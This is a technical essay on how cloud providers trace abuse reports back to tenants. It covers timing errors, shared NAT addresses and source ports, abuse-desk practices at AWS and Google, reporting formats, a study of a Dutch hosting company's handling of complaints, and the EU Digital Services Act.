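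### How much an inaccurate clock matters

A rough calculation shows how accurate the reported time has to be. Suppose that an address changes hands at random, on average λ times per hour. The chance that it doesn't change hands during a period of L hours is e^(−λL). If the clock could be wrong by δ hours in either direction, the true time lies somewhere in a window of 2δ hours, and the chance of at least one change in that window is:

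1 − e^(−2δλ)

If tenants keep an address for two hours on average and the next tenant gets it immediately, λ is 0.5 per hour. If the clock could be off by five minutes in either direction, the window is ten minutes long and the chance that the address changes tenants within it is about 8%. The search is less likely than that to return the wrong tenant, because most changes in the window don't fall between the reported time and the true one. If every moment in the window is equally likely to be the true time, the chance of a wrong result is about 2%.

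A one-hour time-zone mistake is worse, because the chance of a change between the reported time and the true time is 1 − e^(−0.5), or about 39%.

| Average time a tenant keeps the address | Chance of a change, clock uncertain by ±5 minutes | Chance of a change, time wrong by one hour |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 63% | over 99% |
| 2 hours | 8% | 39% |
| 1 day | 0.7% | 4% |
| 30 days | 0.02% | 0.1% |

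The last row roughly matches a hosting company with monthly contracts, which will nearly always identify the right customer even if a report gives the wrong time zone.

Two hours is an assumption, but data from Google suggest that it isn't absurd for short computing jobs. Pauley and colleagues used records of 24 million jobs run on Google's own clusters over 31 days, with at most about 119,000 running at once, so the average job lasted less than four hours. They assumed in their simulation that each job had a public address. They point out that public clouds don't usually give one to such short-lived work, so addresses in a real pool are probably held for longer on average.

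The average can also mislead. A tenant with a website may keep an address for years, but an attacker who changes addresses every ten minutes belongs in the first row of the table, however long other tenants keep theirs. The rate of change also varies over the day, because many tenants add machines when demand is high and release them when it falls.

AWS's 30-minute wait makes small timing errors less harmful than the formula suggests. If nobody can get an address until 30 minutes after the last tenant released it, a five-minute error can lead to a time when nobody held the address, but not to a different tenant. The provider could then search just under 15 minutes either side of the reported time and still find at most one tenant.

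AWS's 30-minute wait before reassigning an address helps only partly when the reported time is off by an hour. If the reported time is an hour too late, the search can return the wrong tenant only if the real holder left within the first 30 minutes of that hour. The chance of this is about 22% when tenants stay for two hours on average. In the rest of the 39% of cases where the holder left during the hour, the search finds no holder, so the provider at least knows that something is wrong with the report. These figures assume that AWS still waits 30 minutes, which researchers have observed but the company has not promised.

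### Checking the result

Several log lines are much better than one if they involve different addresses. Suppose an attacker used five addresses during one night and the victim reports a time for each. If the times are right, all five searches should return the same tenant. If the times are an hour off, some searches will probably return unrelated tenants or nobody. A provider that doesn't know the victim's time zone could try each one and see which makes the results agree.

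This doesn't work if the attacker rents each address through a different account. Pauley and colleagues take that possibility seriously, because attackers can steal other customers' accounts or open new ones with several payment cards. Five tenants could then be five unrelated people or one attacker, and the provider would need other evidence to tell which.

The accused tenant can also check the result by comparing its own records with the victim's report, which AWS includes in its notice, sometimes with log extracts. In the example, the software firm would find that its test server was running at 05:12 UTC but had not tried to log in anywhere. It could reply to the notice and ask which time zone the victim's server uses.

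## When many customers share one address

A search by address and time identifies a single machine only if one machine uses the address at a time. Many cloud machines have no public address of their own and share one through NAT. Even the correct address and time can then leave the provider with dozens of possible machines, which may belong to dozens of tenants.

### How port translation works

A NAT gateway replaces the private address and source port on each outgoing packet with a public address and a port that the gateway has picked. It keeps a table of these replacements so that replies get back to the right machine. Suppose that three machines share the invented address 203.0.113.80:

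| Machine | Private address and port | Public address and port | Destination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web shop | 10.0.1.5, port 40112 | 203.0.113.80, port 51644 | 198.51.100.7, port 443 |
| Test server | 10.0.1.9, port 40112 | 203.0.113.80, port 51645 | 198.51.100.7, port 443 |
| Backup server | 10.0.1.12, port 51644 | 203.0.113.80, port 20310 | 192.0.2.33, port 443 |

The company at 198.51.100.7 sees two visitors with the same address and can tell them apart only by port. If it reports port 51644, somebody has to look it up in the gateway's table. Searching the machines' own logs for 51644 would turn up the backup server, which never contacted the company.

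The entries in the table don't last long. When a connection ends, the gateway can give its port to another machine. Durand and colleagues warn that some internet providers' gateways do this almost immediately, while others wait several minutes. According to Google Cloud's *IP addresses and ports*, its gateways wait 120 seconds by default before reusing a port for the same destination.

One port can also carry connections to several destinations at once. This causes no confusion on Google's gateways, which reserve each port for one virtual machine. But a gateway that assigns a port to each connection separately could give two machines the same port if they contact different destinations. A report should therefore include the victim's address and port as well as the attacker's.

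### Who is behind the shared address

A tenant can set up a gateway for its own machines. An AWS NAT gateway can have up to eight public IPv4 addresses, each supporting up to 55,000 simultaneous connections to any one destination (AWS, *NAT gateway basics*). AWS's newer regional NAT gateway can have up to 32 addresses (AWS, *Understanding Amazon VPC Regional NAT Gateway*). On Google Cloud, a single virtual machine can use several of its gateway's addresses at once, so an attack from one machine may look like an attack from several.

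The addresses all lead to the same tenant because the gateway belongs to that tenant. But the provider's allocation record doesn't show which instance sent the traffic. With Google's default of 64 ports per virtual machine, up to 1,008 machines can share one address.

The tenant may be able to find the instance in its flow logs. *How do I find the top contributors to NAT gateway traffic*, an AWS article, explains how to use these logs to find which machines use the most bandwidth. A tenant can also use them to investigate an abuse report, by searching for the victim's address at the time of the attack. The logs must include two optional fields, which give the packet's original source and final destination, because the ordinary destination field may contain only the gateway's private address. One reader commented below the article that he knew which public address his traffic was going to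 but couldn't tell which of his machines was sending it.

All this works only if the tenant turned on flow logs before the attack. AWS advises tenants who haven't done so to create them, but new logs will help trace only later attacks. AWS and Google run the gateways for their customers, so either company could also keep its own record of which instance had which port. It is less clear whether they keep one, or for how long.

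The tenant is harder to find if the provider runs the shared egress itself. This can happen with serverless functions, where the tenant supplies the code and the provider decides which machine runs it. The traffic generally leaves from an address that the provider manages, unless the tenant has connected the function to the tenant's own network. If functions from several tenants use that address, the allocation record leads back to the provider's own gateway. Arrangements differ between services, and Microsoft's *Default outbound access in Azure* leaves the details of outbound traffic from managed services to each service's documentation.

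Microsoft also gives an outbound address to any Azure virtual machine whose tenant hasn't arranged another route to the internet. Microsoft owns this address and can change it without notice. Its description doesn't specify whether several tenants can use the same address at once. Microsoft does say that pings and fragmented packets don't work, which suggests port translation, since pings and most fragments carry no port numbers. But Microsoft could translate ports without mixing tenants, so this is weak evidence that tenants share addresses.

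After 31 March 2026, Microsoft stopped giving new Azure networks these addresses by default. The industry analyst Helm (2026) wrote in August that the change did not yet affect older networks. A new virtual machine still gets a default address if its tenant puts it in an older network. Microsoft recommends that tenants use their own NAT gateway instead in most cases. As they switch, more Azure traffic should come from addresses that each belong to a known tenant, and investigators will then only need to find the instance.

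A tenant may also rent servers to run a VPN, a proxy or a code sandbox (a service that runs other people's programs in isolation). The cloud provider can identify the tenant, and probably the instance, but it has no account records for the tenant's users. A proxy opens a new connection on each user's behalf, so the source port in the victim's log belongs to the proxy. Only the proxy's log can link that port to a user, and a VPN company that keeps no logs may be unable to identify the user. A hijacked sandbox was involved in one of the AI-agent intrusions of July 2026.

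| Who shares the address | What the provider can find from the address | What remains unknown | Where the answer may be |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tenant's machines | The tenant | The instance | The tenant's flow logs |
| Several tenants, through the provider's gateway | The gateway | The tenant and the instance | The provider's translation records |
| Users of a tenant's VPN, proxy or sandbox | The tenant and usually the instance | The end user | The logs of the tenant's service |

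### What the source port adds

If a provider's gateway gives each tenant a fixed block of ports, the provider can find the tenant without a log of individual connections. The gateway doesn't use ports 0 to 1,023, which leaves 64,512. Divided into blocks of 1,024, they are enough for 63 tenants:

64,512 ÷ 1,024 = 63

An abuse report without a port therefore leaves up to 63 candidates. If the report gives port 51644, the provider can calculate which block it falls in:

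(51,644 − 1,024) ÷ 1,024 ≈ 49.4

There are 49 full blocks below this port, so it belongs to the fiftieth, which runs from 51,200 to 52,223. One tenant had that block at the time. The provider still needs to know the time of the traffic, because blocks can be reassigned just as addresses can.

Some internet providers put many subscribers behind one address, a practice known as carrier-grade NAT. In *Deterministic Address Mapping to Reduce Logging in Carrier-Grade NAT Deployments*, Donley, Grundemann and colleagues (2014) proposed giving each subscriber a fixed block of ports. In their example, 14 subscribers share an address and each gets 4,032 ports. The first has ports 1,024 to 5,055, the second has the next 4,032, and so on. The remaining 8,064 ports are reserved for subscribers who run out.

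If a report mentions port 2,001, the internet provider can calculate that it belongs to the first subscriber. If it mentions port 58,204, which is in the reserve, the provider has to check a log. But the gateway hands out the reserve in batches of 100 ports, so a subscriber who takes 1,000 extra ports creates only ten log entries. The provider must also keep a record of the gateway's configuration for each day, because the calculation gives the wrong subscriber if the block size has changed since.

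Fixed blocks waste ports, because a quiet subscriber gets as many as a busy one. Donley and colleagues accept that providers who want to put very many subscribers behind each address would do better to assign ports as needed. Google lets its customers choose either method. In its dynamic mode, the gateway doubles a virtual machine's ports when they are about to run out and takes the extra ones back when demand falls. An investigator can then trace a port number to the right machine only if somebody has logged these changes.

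### Searching without a port

If the victim didn't record the source port, the provider may still be able to search its flow logs for every tenant behind the shared address who connected to the victim's address at about the reported time. If the victim is a small company with few visitors, there may be only one such tenant.

A popular service will have many more matches. Suppose that 10,000 tenants share a pool of addresses and that 5% of them contact the service in any given minute. A search for one sighting of the attacker would return about 500 innocent tenants along with the guilty one. But if the victim saw the attacker several times, the provider can run a search for each sighting and keep only the tenants that appear in all of them. With N innocent tenants, a chance p that each one matches a sighting, and k independent sightings, the expected number of innocent matches is:

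N × p^k

After three sightings, an average of about 1.25 innocent tenants (10,000 × 0.05³) still match, so the chance that the attacker is the only match is 29%. A fourth sighting raises that chance to 94%.

This works far less well if the victim's clock is inaccurate. If it could be five minutes off in either direction, the provider has to search a ten-minute window, and about 40% of tenants will have contacted the service in that window (assuming activity in one minute doesn't depend on activity in the minute before). After three sightings, about 650 innocent tenants still match.

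Independence is the weakest assumption. Many programs contact a popular service on a schedule, for example to check for updates or to back up files. Suppose that 100 of the 10,000 tenants contact the service every minute and the others do so less often, so that the overall share is still 5%. Those 100 tenants will match every sighting, however many the victim reports:

| Sightings | Independent tenants, accurate clock | Independent tenants, clock uncertain by ±5 minutes | 100 tenants connect every minute, accurate clock |
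|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 4,000 | 500 |
| 2 | 25 | 1,600 | 116 |
| 3 | 1.25 | 650 | 101 |
| 4 | 0.06 | 260 | 100 |

Sightings from several victims are more useful. Many tenants may contact a large code-hosting site every minute, but few have any reason to contact the same three small companies as the attacker. The search can also wrongly eliminate the attacker, who won't appear in every list if he used a different account for each attempt or if one reported time is wrong. A provider that finds no match should repeat the search, leaving out one sighting at a time, before concluding that the traffic came from somewhere else.

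Belgium set a limit on address sharing partly so that police could identify suspects by comparing lists of users. *Carrier Grade NAT (CGN) and Crime Attribution Online*, Mounier's presentation for Europol, the EU's police agency, describes a voluntary agreement from 2012 that set a maximum of 16 users per address. If the police had seen a suspect at several addresses, they could get a list of at most 16 people for each address and look for a name that appeared on every list. They didn't need a record of the websites people had visited. By 2017 most Belgian operators kept to the limit, and the mobile addresses that the police asked about had an average of four users.

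### How often the port is missing

A web server that follows its software's default settings probably doesn't record source ports. In *Approaches to Address the Availability of Information in Criminal Investigations*, O'Reilly (2018) checked the documentation of 16 common server programs. Thirteen could log the port, but two did so only in a more detailed mode that would slow the server and fill its disks. Only OpenSSH, a remote-login program, included the port in a default log format. These findings describe software from around 2017 and are weak evidence of how administrators had configured their servers, but O'Reilly considered port logging rare in practice, seven years after Durand and colleagues had recommended it.

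O'Reilly thought most administrators didn't know they might need the port. Changing the log format can also break programs that expect the old one. Storage is hardly the reason, since the port takes about six bytes per log line.

A server behind a load balancer or proxy may record the port that this intermediate machine used instead of the original one. O'Reilly recommends that the intermediate machine pass on the original port, which the web's "Forwarded" header allows. He is less strict than Durand and colleagues about the clock's accuracy, because an investigator can measure how far off a consistent clock is and correct for that afterwards.

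The best evidence of how missing ports hinder tracing comes from police investigations of people behind carrier-grade NAT, not from clouds. Europol's *Carrier-Grade Network Address Translation (CGN) and the Going Dark Problem* (2017) reports that, in an August 2016 survey, 80% of European cyber-investigators said they regularly had trouble identifying suspects because of carrier-grade NAT. (O'Reilly gives 90%, citing a different Europol report.) One country said that more than half of its criminal investigations involved mobile addresses, and that it couldn't attribute 90% of those for the same reason.

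Europol was campaigning for better logging when it published these figures, and it didn't say how many investigators answered the survey. Its individual cases are easier to assess. In France in 2016, investigators found child abuse material on a cloud storage service. The service had logged the uploader's address and the time but not the source port, and 50 customers of an internet provider had been using that address, so the police investigated all 50. According to Mounier, this delayed the case by several months and violated the privacy of 49 innocent people.

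Swiss authorities couldn't identify a mobile user who had advertised an AK-47 on a French-language hunting site, because the site hadn't logged the port, and they closed the case. German prosecutors had to abandon the same line of enquiry against chat forum members suspected of supporting ISIS.

Address sharing remains common. In October 2025, Giotsas and Fayed described in *One IP address, many users* how Cloudflare detects it. They collected more than 200,000 addresses that internet providers used for carrier-grade NAT and 180,000 that belonged to VPNs and proxies. They identified the carrier-grade NAT addresses partly through measurements from more than 9,000 volunteer-hosted probes and names such as "cgnat" in public address records. They found VPN addresses in part by subscribing to the services and noting which addresses their own traffic came from. They then trained a classifier to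 recognise shared addresses from the variety of traffic behind them, and it classified 98% of test addresses correctly.

These are counts of training examples, not estimates of how many shared addresses exist, and the classifier's categories don't include cloud gateways shared by several tenants. Still, the classifier shows that an outsider can often tell that an address is shared, even though only the gateway's operator can say who was using it. A victim who knew that an address was shared would have good reason to look for the source port before writing to anyone.

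Giotsas and Fayed worried mainly about people who get blocked because of what someone else sharing their address does. Cloudflare's customers limited traffic from carrier-grade NAT addresses three times as often as traffic from other addresses, although bots accounted for a smaller average share of the carrier-grade NAT traffic (7%, compared with 13.1%). Blocking a cloud gateway shared by several tenants could harm innocent users in the same way.

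### The dispute over connection logs

A gateway operator could log the destination of every connection, then search the log for the victim's address whenever a report lacked a port. The log would also show everyone the operator's customers had contacted.

Such a list takes a lot of storage. Donley and colleagues cite American internet providers that counted an average of 33,000 connections per household per day. At 150 bytes per connection, even with the destination left out, this comes to about 5 megabytes a day for one household and 150 terabytes a month for a million of them. Compression typically reduces this to a half or a third. A busy cloud tenant could easily make more connections than a household, so these figures can't be applied directly to clouds. O'Reilly considers volume a legitimate objection in practice, though not in principle, since somebody also has to search the logs.

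Assigning ports in blocks resolves most of the storage objection. It also helps protect privacy because the provider has to record only who had which ports, not whom each customer contacted. Donley and colleagues argue that this gives subscribers as much privacy as having their own public address. The French network engineer Bortzmeyer (2014) was more critical, introducing their document in *RFC 7422* as one "pour Big Brother" (for Big Brother).

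However, a website that knows the size of sequential blocks can guess that visits from ports 51,300 and 51,900 came from the same subscriber. Donley and colleagues suggest distributing the ports in a less predictable pattern, which the provider can still reverse but outsiders can't easily work out.

Port logging on the victim's side has also met resistance. In June 2014, after the revelations about government surveillance, someone wrote to an IETF mailing list to report concerns about the recommendations of Durand and colleagues. O'Reilly replies that servers already log addresses, and that adding the port creates no apparent further risk to privacy. This is only partly convincing, because if 63 tenants share an address, the port singles out one of them. But the server's owner can't identify that tenant without help from the gateway's operator, and an operator that logs only port blocks doesn't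 know which sites the tenant visited. Neither has the whole record, which seems considerably better for privacy than logging every destination in one place.

Europol argues that missing logs harm privacy too, since the police have to investigate everyone behind the address. The French case supports this. But Europol's public campaign asked people whether they were sharing an address with a criminal, and a security consultant quoted in SecurityWeek's *Europol Looks to Solve IP-Based Attribution Challenges* called this a "nothing to hide" scare tactic.

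Britain's Investigatory Powers Act of 2016 allows address sharing but requires the gateway's operator to log who was using which address and when, according to Perry in *Europol Communication on Carrier-Grade NAT*, a message to a network operators' mailing list. Hogewoning (2017) pointed out in the same discussion that the other party to the connection may be outside Britain and may not have logged the port, or may have a clock that is well off. The police then couldn't pick out one customer, even with complete records from the operator.

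### IPv6

IPv6 addresses are so plentiful that there is little reason to share them. Durand and colleagues didn't expect sharing under IPv6 and recommended logging ports for IPv6 traffic mostly for consistency. A customer usually gets a large block of IPv6 addresses and may change addresses within it, so a provider would look up who held the block.

A machine with an IPv6 address can still end up behind a shared IPv4 address. AWS's and Google's gateways can translate IPv6 traffic so that it reaches IPv4-only services. A victim with an IPv4-only server will then see the gateway's address and will still need the source port.

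## How an abuse desk handles a report

An abuse desk has to find the right tenant and decide whether to believe the report, whether to warn the tenant, and how much of the tenant's service to switch off. M3AAWG's *Abuse Desk Common Practices* notes that abuse desks rarely have enough staff for the thousands of complaints and escalations they receive each day.

### A report's path through AWS

Suppose that the bakery from the earlier example rents its server from AWS, and the company whose login page the intruder attacked wants to report him. AWS accepts reports through a web form or by email, and says that it processes the form faster. It has no API for abuse reports, meaning no interface through which the company's own software could file them. The company's report might look like this:

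```
Type of abuse:  intrusion attempt (password guessing)
Time:           2026-09-14T03:12:07Z
Source:         203.0.113.45, port 51644, TCP
Target:         198.51.100.7, port 443, TCP
Log extract:    340 login attempts between 03:11 and 03:14 UTC
```

Once AWS has worked out which customer had the IP address, it emails a notice to the account's primary contact, and to its security contact if the customer has added one. Customers with more expensive support plans also hear from their account team. The bakery probably has only a primary contact, and that email address might belong to somebody who set up the account years ago and has since left.

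AWS tells tenants to look in the notice for instance IDs, addresses and times. The instance ID matters most to the bakery, because its web shop got a new public address when the bakery restarted the machine after the attack.

Some notices set a deadline for a reply, but AWS's public guidance doesn't give a standard one. A tenant who misses the deadline may lose the affected resources or the whole account. Tenants can dispute the report or, in exceptional cases, ask for more time. If AWS has already cut off a machine and the tenant can't get in to repair it, the tenant can ask for access and promise to fix the problem immediately. Honest tenants need a way to regain access, but an attacker could make the same promise.

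Meanwhile, the victim hears little, because AWS shares information only with the permission of whoever controls the resource. AWS mediates between the two sides if necessary. It doesn't say how long a case should take, and it asks people not to file another report about the same issue while they wait. If the attack continues, the victim can reply to the existing email thread with new evidence.

### Google and Cloudflare

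Google has a separate form for its virtual machines. The form has fields for the source and destination addresses, the protocol and the destination port, but none for the source port. It also records the time only to the minute. These details are usually enough if the machine has its own public address. If several machines share a gateway, the victim should put the source port and the exact second in the free-text field for logs.

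Google doesn't give the reporter's name or email address to the tenant, but it may forward the rest of the report. It contacts the reporter only if it needs more information, whereas AWS also sends a message when it has resolved the case. Google says it typically handles requests within a week, but doesn't define "handles". A week is a long time if somebody is guessing passwords, though the estimate covers everything from intrusion attempts to excessive web crawling.

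Cloudflare's notices concern a web address rather than an instance. Cloudflare publishes its 24-hour limit for replies, while AWS customers learn of any deadline from the notice.

### Reports that software can read

An abuse desk that receives thousands of emails in different formats has to read them by hand or write software for each format. *An Extensible Format for Email Feedback Reports* (Shafranovich, Levine and Kucherawy, 2010) defined the Abuse Reporting Format (ARF) to solve this problem for email operators.

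An ARF report is an email with three parts. The first is an explanation for a human reader. The second contains fields for software, such as the sending server's address and the time the message arrived. The third is the main evidence, the original email or at least its header. If the parts conflict, the recipient should trust the original email over the fields and disregard the explanation. Shafranovich and colleagues also warn recipients not to assume the fields are accurate.

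ARF originally had no field for the source port. The IETF's *Source Ports in Abuse Reporting Format (ARF) Reports* added one for cases where several customers share an address. But ARF is still a format for complaints about email, and its designers advised against using it for anything else, so it doesn't suit the company with the login page, which has no offending email to attach.

Its report would fit better in the eXtended Abuse Reporting Format (XARF), which also covers network attacks. In version 3, XARF's developers kept ARF's three-part email but replaced the original message with a block of structured data. They archived that version in June 2026 and now direct new users to version 4. The main fields of a version 4 report about the bakery's server might be:

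```
"timestamp":         "2026-09-14T03:12:07Z",
"source_identifier": "203.0.113.45",
"source_port":       51644,
"category":          "connection",
"confidence":        0.95
```

*xarf-rs 0.1.3*, a software library for XARF version 4, requires a timestamp and source identifier but only recommends a source port. A report without the port can therefore meet the standard and still leave the provider with dozens of possible sources behind a shared address.

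Abusix's *XARF overview* promotes XARF as a common format for reporters and networks. The format only helps if the abuse desk's software can read it, and AWS asks for a CSV file when a report covers many addresses. A standard format also doesn't improve the evidence in a report. Automated reporting can even add to a desk's backlog, as Bijmans and colleagues found at a Dutch hosting company, where one system sent the same denial-of-service complaint every 15 seconds.

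### Which reports come first

M3AAWG's *Anti-Abuse Best Common Practices for Hosting and Cloud Service Providers* (2015) recommends five priority levels for deciding which reports to read first. Child sexual abuse material, other harmful content and theft of the provider's own data are critical. C2 servers, denial-of-service attacks and data theft on or from the network come next. Malware, phishing and password guessing are medium priority, spam is low, and port scanning is very low. A port scan checks which services a machine offers and often leads to nothing further.

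The priority abuse desks give copyright complaints varies by country. In North America, they may rank these complaints alongside reports of command-and-control (C2) servers, because American law protects a hosting company from liability for its customers' infringements only if it responds to complaints.

The priorities are a starting point. M3AAWG tells desks to consider the scale of the abuse, the source of the report and possible damage to the provider's reputation. A huge spam campaign, for example, may be more urgent than a C2 server whose botnet is dormant. The login attempts from the bakery's server would normally be medium priority, but if the company reported that the intruder had got in and was copying customer records, the desk should probably raise the case's priority.

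M3AAWG also suggests giving trusted reporters a faster route, though a denial-of-service attack should still take priority over a trusted reporter's spam complaint. It recommends that desks use searchable ticket systems so staff can collect all the reports about one incident instead of answering each separately.

### What one company did with 1.3 million reports

The best evidence of how an abuse desk handles reports in practice comes from the Dutch company whose records investigators seized in 2020. It had been on lists of the worst hosting companies since the early 2010s, and police, security companies and journalists had called it bulletproof. It changed its brand name several times, moved its registration to the Seychelles, and was still in business in 2025.

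Bijmans and colleagues analysed 1,309,540 abuse reports from August 2011 to September 2020, or about 390 a day. Fewer than five people at the company dealt with clients. They sent 9,227 abuse notices in those nine years, which the researchers linked to 34,240 reports, or 2.6% of the total.

Some notices were replies within the ticket that contained the original report, which made them easy to match. For the others, the researchers looked for reports about the same IP address from the two weeks before the notice. One notice could therefore match many reports, and one matched 1,575 spam complaints from a single day. The researchers couldn't match 3,120 notices to any report, so they counted each as matching one. Leaving these notices out would lower the share to about 2.4%.

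They sorted the reports by searching for keywords, which gave the right category for 95 of 100 reports they checked by hand:

| Type of abuse | M3AAWG priority | Reports | Share linked to a notice | Median time to notify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child abuse material and other harmful content | Critical | 9,247 | 45.6% | 0 hours |
| C2 servers and denial-of-service attacks | High | 9,480 | 11.1% | 27.5 hours |
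| Malware, phishing and password guessing | Medium | 146,572 | 8.6% | 67.7 hours |
| Spam | Low | 40,118 | 19.0% | 34 hours |
| Port scanning and comment spam | Very low | 68,546 | 3.9% | 46.6 hours |
| Copyright and trademarks | Varies | 1,000,730 | 0.4% | 123.7 hours |
| Unknown | None | 48,167 | 7.5% | 44.5 hours |

Copyright complaints made up 77% of the reports and lowered the overall rate, which would have been 9.7% without them. For C2 servers and denial-of-service attacks, the paper's text gives a rate of 11.7%, but its counts (1,050 of 9,480 reports) give 11.1%.

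The 27.5-hour median covers only reports that led to a notice, and most did not. Several victims may report the same machine, so the share of reports that led to a notice isn't the same as the share of incidents that did. The C2 and denial-of-service reports concerned 1,221 clients, and the company sent 757 notices about such abuse. Even if each notice went to a different client, the company never told at least 464 clients about the complaints against them.

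A notice also doesn't mean the attack stopped. Many of the most heavily reported clients were resellers, who had to pass the complaint on to their own customers. One reseller told the company "we can't control every client" and said it had missed all the recent reports.

### What made the company act

The company paid most attention to reporters who could hurt its business. Spamhaus, an anti-spam organisation, publishes blocklists that many mail servers use to reject messages. If a hosting company ignores a listing, Spamhaus can extend it from one address to a larger block and eventually to the company's whole network.

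In December 2011, the Dutch company told a client that it hadn't cared when Spamhaus listed the client's addresses. Then Spamhaus listed all of the company's addresses, and thousands of people could no longer send email. Over the whole period, 84% of Spamhaus's reports in the C2 and denial-of-service category led to a notice. Clients had six hours to fix the problem, and the company automatically suspended those who didn't react.

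Spamhaus's pressure also helps explain why spam reports led to notices more often than reports of malware and phishing, which M3AAWG considers more urgent. About 60% of Spamhaus's spam reports led to a notice. The only other spam reporter that got much of a response was Level 3, a network that exchanged traffic with the company and forwarded complaints about it. The company sent 93 notices based on Level 3's reports. Bijmans and colleagues suggest that the company may have been afraid of losing the connection.

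Some reporters got results without a blocklist, so pressure can't be the only reason the cloud provider acted on reports. NetCraft, which specialises in getting phishing sites taken down, sends detailed reports and then checks whether the page has disappeared. The provider sent notices in response to 72% of NetCraft's phishing reports, but it rarely acted on reports from Fail2Ban, a program that blocks addresses after repeated failed logins and can automatically send complaints to the network's owner. Fail2Ban sent at least 57,562 reports, or 39% of the malware, phishing and password-guessing category.

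Spamhaus and NetCraft probably sent better evidence than an unattended program did, so the study can't fully separate the effect of good evidence from that of pressure. Either way, an automatic complaint from the company with the attacked login page would have been unlikely to succeed. Bijmans and colleagues suggest that victims consider reporting to a trusted or powerful organisation instead. This seems sensible for a C2 server that Spamhaus can list, but less useful for a few hundred password guesses that only one company has seen.

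The company handled denial-of-service attacks differently because it could see them itself. Floods of outgoing packets slowed its network for other clients, so it monitored for them and sometimes stepped in before anyone complained. In one case it limited the speed of the attacking server's connection. It terminated four clients over such attacks, the only terminations the researchers identified. One reseller was the subject of more than 18,000 reports of malware, phishing and password guessing but never lost its account. In 2014 the company shut off all of another reseller's servers, accusing it of offering bulletproof hosting, but the two resumed business after some negotiation.

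The authorities also influenced how the company handled reports, mainly those about child abuse material. One client ran image-hosting sites that drew 585 reports in four years, most of which led to a notice and quick action by the client. The police eventually forced the company to shut down one of the sites. As the Dutch government increased its pressure on bad hosting companies, the notification rate for this category rose to 66% in 2019 and 85% in 2020. By then the company had set up a website for takedown requests, and 94% of the reports submitted there led to a swift notice. It told clients that the authorities demanded these notices and that "we don't want to play judge ourselves".

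A complaint could make the next trace harder. After repeated requests on behalf of the English Premier League, the company asked one client for permission to move its server to another IP address instead of telling the client to remove the material.

### Why large clouds may behave differently

Bijmans and colleagues warn against applying their percentages to the rest of the industry. They studied this company because investigators had raided it, and investigators don't pick companies at random. The records were also incomplete, since staff had probably deleted some reports from the mailboxes and may have handled others by phone.

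A hyperscaler, a giant cloud provider such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft, has different incentives too. Spamhaus could put the Dutch company's entire network on a blocklist, but few mail operators could realistically reject everything from Amazon. Large clouds are therefore probably less vulnerable to the pressure that worked best on the Dutch company. They do, however, have more staff, software that can detect abuse, and large corporate customers who expect a clean network. AWS and Google don't give tenant notification rates in their guidance for reporters, so it would be wrong to assume that hyperscalers notify tenants about 11.1% of C2 and denial-of-service reports, or that they do better because they are respectable.

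The Dutch company ignored most abuse reports but responded to some, and the researchers found little sign that it had set out to help criminals, so "bulletproof" was not quite the right label. Its network didn't look especially suspicious from outside either. About 43% of its address announcements lasted less than half a year, which earlier research had treated as a warning sign, but the figure for three reputable Dutch companies was between 47% and 81%. The companies with bad reputations did add and remove more of their address space each year, but that doesn't show whether anyone was reading the abuse mail.

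### Whether to warn the tenant

A desk that receives a credible report often can't tell whether the tenant is guilty. The same login attempts could come from an attacker's own server or from the bakery's. The report could also be false, like the complaints about forged traffic that took some Tor relays offline. Each response has different effects in these three cases:

| Response | The report is false | An intruder is using the tenant's machine | The tenant is the attacker |
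|---|---|---|---|
| Notify and wait | The tenant can correct the mistake | The tenant can remove the intruder, but the attack may continue until then | The attacker has time to delete evidence and move |
| Restrict traffic | Part of an innocent business may stop working | The attack may stop while the business continues | The attack may stop, but the attacker learns that somebody has noticed |
| Suspend the machine | An innocent business goes offline | Both the attack and the business stop | The attack stops until the attacker rents another machine |

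AWS includes the victim's report in the notice it sends to the customer, and Google may forward the target's address and the logs. If the customer is an attacker who has been trying many companies, he would then know which one had detected him.

A simple model shows when it makes sense to suspend a machine before hearing from the tenant. Let p be the probability that the report is correct. Let H be the harm the attack would do while the desk waited, and B the loss to an innocent tenant whose machine went offline. If the report is correct, the tenant has to stop or isolate the machine anyway, so the model ignores the cost of an outage in that case. Suspending first is better if:

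p × H > (1 − p) × B, which means p > B / (B + H)

Suppose waiting would cost the victims €1,000. If an outage would cost the bakery €200, the desk should suspend first if it is more than 17% sure that the report is correct. For a hospital's booking system, where an outage might cost €20,000, it should be more than 95% sure. For an hour-old server with no visitors, where the loss might be €10, being 1% sure would be enough.

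Nobody on an abuse desk knows these amounts, but the model helps explain why the desk might be less patient with a new account than with an established one. It also shows why narrower measures are useful. If the provider blocks the bakery's server from opening new connections but lets customers reach the web shop, B falls, though it may not fall to zero because the shop might need an outgoing connection to take card payments.

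### From a notice to termination

M3AAWG recommends that a desk confirm the complaint before contacting the customer. The notice should explain the problem, include instructions the provider has checked, and identify the terms or laws the customer may have broken. The customer then gets time to fix the problem. The desk confirms that the abuse has stopped, closes the case and tells the reporter if necessary.

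If a customer doesn't respond, the provider can suspend the service or disable only part of it. For example, it could block a customer who keeps sending spam from sending email but leave their website running. M3AAWG reserves termination for unresponsive customers who continue to cause abuse. The factors it lists include the number and type of violations, how quickly the customer resolved them, and the account's size and service level. Account size and service level are commercial considerations, and they could give a large reseller more chances than a small business.

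An ordinary customer gets a set period to retrieve data after termination. M3AAWG says fraudulent customers shouldn't get their data back, and warns desks not to alert them before acting. Spamhaus' *How hosting providers can battle fraudulent sign-ups* describes customers who open accounts only to send spam or run C2 servers and similar operations. They expect the provider to terminate them quickly, so they usually pay with stolen credit cards or hijacked PayPal accounts. These customers are the clearest case for skipping the notice, because they have little reason to answer one except to gain time.

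The desk still has to recognise the fraud. A stolen card is strong evidence, and so is a connection to an account the provider has already terminated. M3AAWG recommends keeping records of terminated accounts partly for this reason. The attack alone is much weaker evidence, as the bakery's case shows. If a denial-of-service attack is still under way, the desk may reasonably restrict the traffic and notify the tenant immediately afterwards, whoever is responsible.

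### The EU's Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act, which has applied in full since February 2024, limits how far a hosting company can ignore complaints. Under its notice-and-action procedure, hosting services, including cloud providers, must let anyone report specific content they consider illegal. The provider must then assess the notice in a timely and careful way, but it can reject the notice as wrong and leave the material online.

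The Act defines illegal content as information that breaks EU or national law, either in itself or in relation to an activity. A phishing page fits this definition well, but login attempts from the bakery's server fit less well because they are actions by the machine rather than stored material. A C2 server is somewhere in between, because the victim could point to the malware or commands on it but might know only that infected machines connect to its address. Read cautiously, the Act covers illegal material used in a network attack but doesn't create a general duty to act on every report of hostile traffic.

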